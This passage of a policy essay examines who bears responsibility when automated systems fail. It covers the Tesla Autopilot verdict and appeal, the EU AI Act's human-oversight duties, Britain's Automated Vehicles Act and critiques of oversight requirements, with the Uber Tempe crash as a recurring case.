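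At the trial in Miami, Tesla argued that McGee alone was to blame, partly because he had his foot on the accelerator, which overrode the system's control of speed. The plaintiffs argued that Tesla let drivers use Autopilot on roads it was not designed for and exaggerated what the system could do. In August 2025, the jury found Tesla 33% responsible for the crash and McGee 67%.

According to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026), the compensatory damages were $19.5 million for Benavides' estate and $23.1 million for Angulo. These sums are Tesla's 33% share of the losses, which the jury put at about $129 million. The jury added $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish a defendant. Tesla therefore owes about $243 million, although the jury held the driver twice as responsible as Tesla for the crash.

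This does not look like a moral crumple zone, because the driver, who got most of the responsibility, also had considerable control, and the finding did not protect the manufacturer. One reason for the difference from Tempe is that a civil jury can divide fault by percentage, while a prosecutor has to decide whether to charge each party. Injured people also have a reason to sue whoever can pay. Uber also paid after the Tempe crash, but it settled with Herzberg's husband and daughter within two weeks, so no jury assigned it a percentage of the fault.

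In February 2026, Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict, ruling that the evidence "more than supports" it (Insurance Journal, 2026). Tesla has appealed to the US Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's case page, *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026), still listed the appeal as pending in August.

Tesla's supporters filed several briefs in July. Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) argues that the punitive award has no legal basis because the jury found the driver primarily responsible. But a company's share of responsibility for a crash does not determine how wrongful its conduct was. A manufacturer could knowingly sell a dangerous product and still be only one third responsible for a crash whose driver was looking for his phone. The foundation also argues that Tesla did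 nothing reprehensible, which would be a better reason to cancel the award if the court accepts it.

The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia filed a brief asking the court to throw out the judgment against Tesla or, if it upholds Tesla's liability, to limit punitive damages to three times the compensatory damages (Electrek, *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*). If only Tesla's share of the compensatory damages is counted, the limit would be about $128 million, and Tesla would owe about $170 million in total.

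The U.S. Chamber of Commerce objects to a legal duty to adopt safety features that are not yet standard in the industry. Without some limit on liability, a jury could decide after any crash that the car should have had whatever feature would have prevented it. But if manufacturers are liable only for leaving out features their competitors already include, a whole industry can avoid liability by being slow to adopt them. In 2017, the NTSB recommended that six manufacturers, including Tesla, develop better ways to sense whether drivers were paying attention. A company that has received such a warning would struggle to argue that the need was unforeseeable.

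### Duties under the EU's AI Act

Courts assign responsibility after a failure. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets out in advance what companies must do so that people can oversee "high-risk" systems, such as software that ranks job applicants or assesses creditworthiness.

Article 14 requires the provider, usually the company that develops the system, to design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, those people must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, a term the article uses.

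Article 26 applies to the deployer, the organisation or professional that uses the system. The deployer has to follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. If a similar law had covered the Royal Majesty's autopilot, the cruise line would have had to show that three weeks of watching colleagues was enough training, and the manufacturers would have had to make the loss of the satellite signal noticeable from the console.

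Neither article is in force for high-risk systems yet. Both were due to apply from August 2026, but the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment in July postponed these duties. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in the Act, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices and lifts.

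Employees who oversee a system for their employer are not deployers, so these articles do not make them personally liable for its mistakes. A doctor with her own practice, however, could be a deployer. Other laws determine who has to compensate an injured person, and the Act does not stop an employer from disciplining an operator who missed an error. A company could therefore comply with Article 26 by naming a trained overseer and still blame that person when something goes wrong.

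### Immunity for users in Britain

By contrast, Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 relieves people of responsibility for how some cars drive, rather than asking them to oversee the system. The government must first authorise the car as self-driving, which requires that it can travel safely and legally without anyone monitoring it. While the car is driving itself, the person who would otherwise be the driver (the "user-in-charge") does not commit an offence because of the way it drives. A company authorised by the government is responsible for how the car behaves.

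The immunity has limits. The user must remain fit to drive and able to respond to a request to take over. The car must give her time to do so, but she is responsible for the driving again once that time runs out. She also keeps duties unrelated to steering, such as insuring the car and making sure that children wear seat belts. The immunity covers criminal offences, not compensation. Under a 2018 law, the insurer must generally pay compensation first.

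The Act would not have helped the operator in Tempe or the driver in Key Largo. Both cars depended on constant human supervision, so neither could have qualified as self-driving. The Act's main advantage is a clear boundary. A driver either has to watch the road or does not, and a manufacturer can't advertise a car as driving itself and then blame the owner for believing it. People whose cars fall just short of the boundary get no immunity, even though they may find it as hard to keep watching the road as people in qualifying cars would. In 2025, the government said it aimed to put the whole scheme into effect in the second half of 2027.

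### Oversight without control

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green reviewed 41 policies that call for people to oversee government algorithms. He argues that people are mostly unable to do what the policies expect of them, such as recognising when an algorithm is wrong. He argues that the policies therefore do harm, because they make faulty algorithms seem safe enough to use and let agencies and vendors shift responsibility to the people who were supposed to catch the mistakes.

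Uber knew that the driving system it was testing in Tempe was unfinished and would fail, and it relied on an operator to make the testing acceptable. Its rules required her to keep her hands above the wheel and her foot above the brake. The rules did little to keep her attentive, but after the crash they made it easy to establish what she had done wrong.

Laws can answer part of this objection by requiring that operators have real authority and that systems be suitably designed, as the AI Act does. An operator who can stop a system, and whose employer supports her when she does, has more than a nominal role. The Act also requires that people be able to remain aware of automation bias, but this is weak protection. In Skitka's research, training on automation bias reduced commission errors but not omission errors, and the operator in Tempe made an omission error.

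Another answer is to change how the operator and the system interact. Jovchevski and colleagues recommend "epistemic friction", meaning features that make operators stop and think. They propose reflection machines, which prompt operators to examine their own decisions, and defeaters, which draw attention to reasons to doubt the system's advice. This might have helped on the Royal Majesty, where a prompt to compare the GPS with the radio navigation system would have revealed the error with hours to spare. An operator in a car 1.2 seconds from a collision has no time to reflect, so automatic braking is a better safeguard there.

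Green wants agencies to justify using an algorithm in the first place and show evidence that their planned oversight will work, and the public to review and approve the decision before the system goes into use. He does not propose removing the human, which can leave nobody to correct an obvious mistake. The NTSB recommended a similar advance review after the Tempe crash. It asked Arizona to require companies to submit a plan for dealing with inattentive operators, and to have experts evaluate the plan before granting permission to test.

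This kind of evidence is hard to collect for systems that seldom fail, because a short trial may include no failures for the operator to catch. But a company can still measure whether its operators are watching. Uber's cameras were already recording them, and supervisors could have learned a good deal by reviewing a random hour of video each week.
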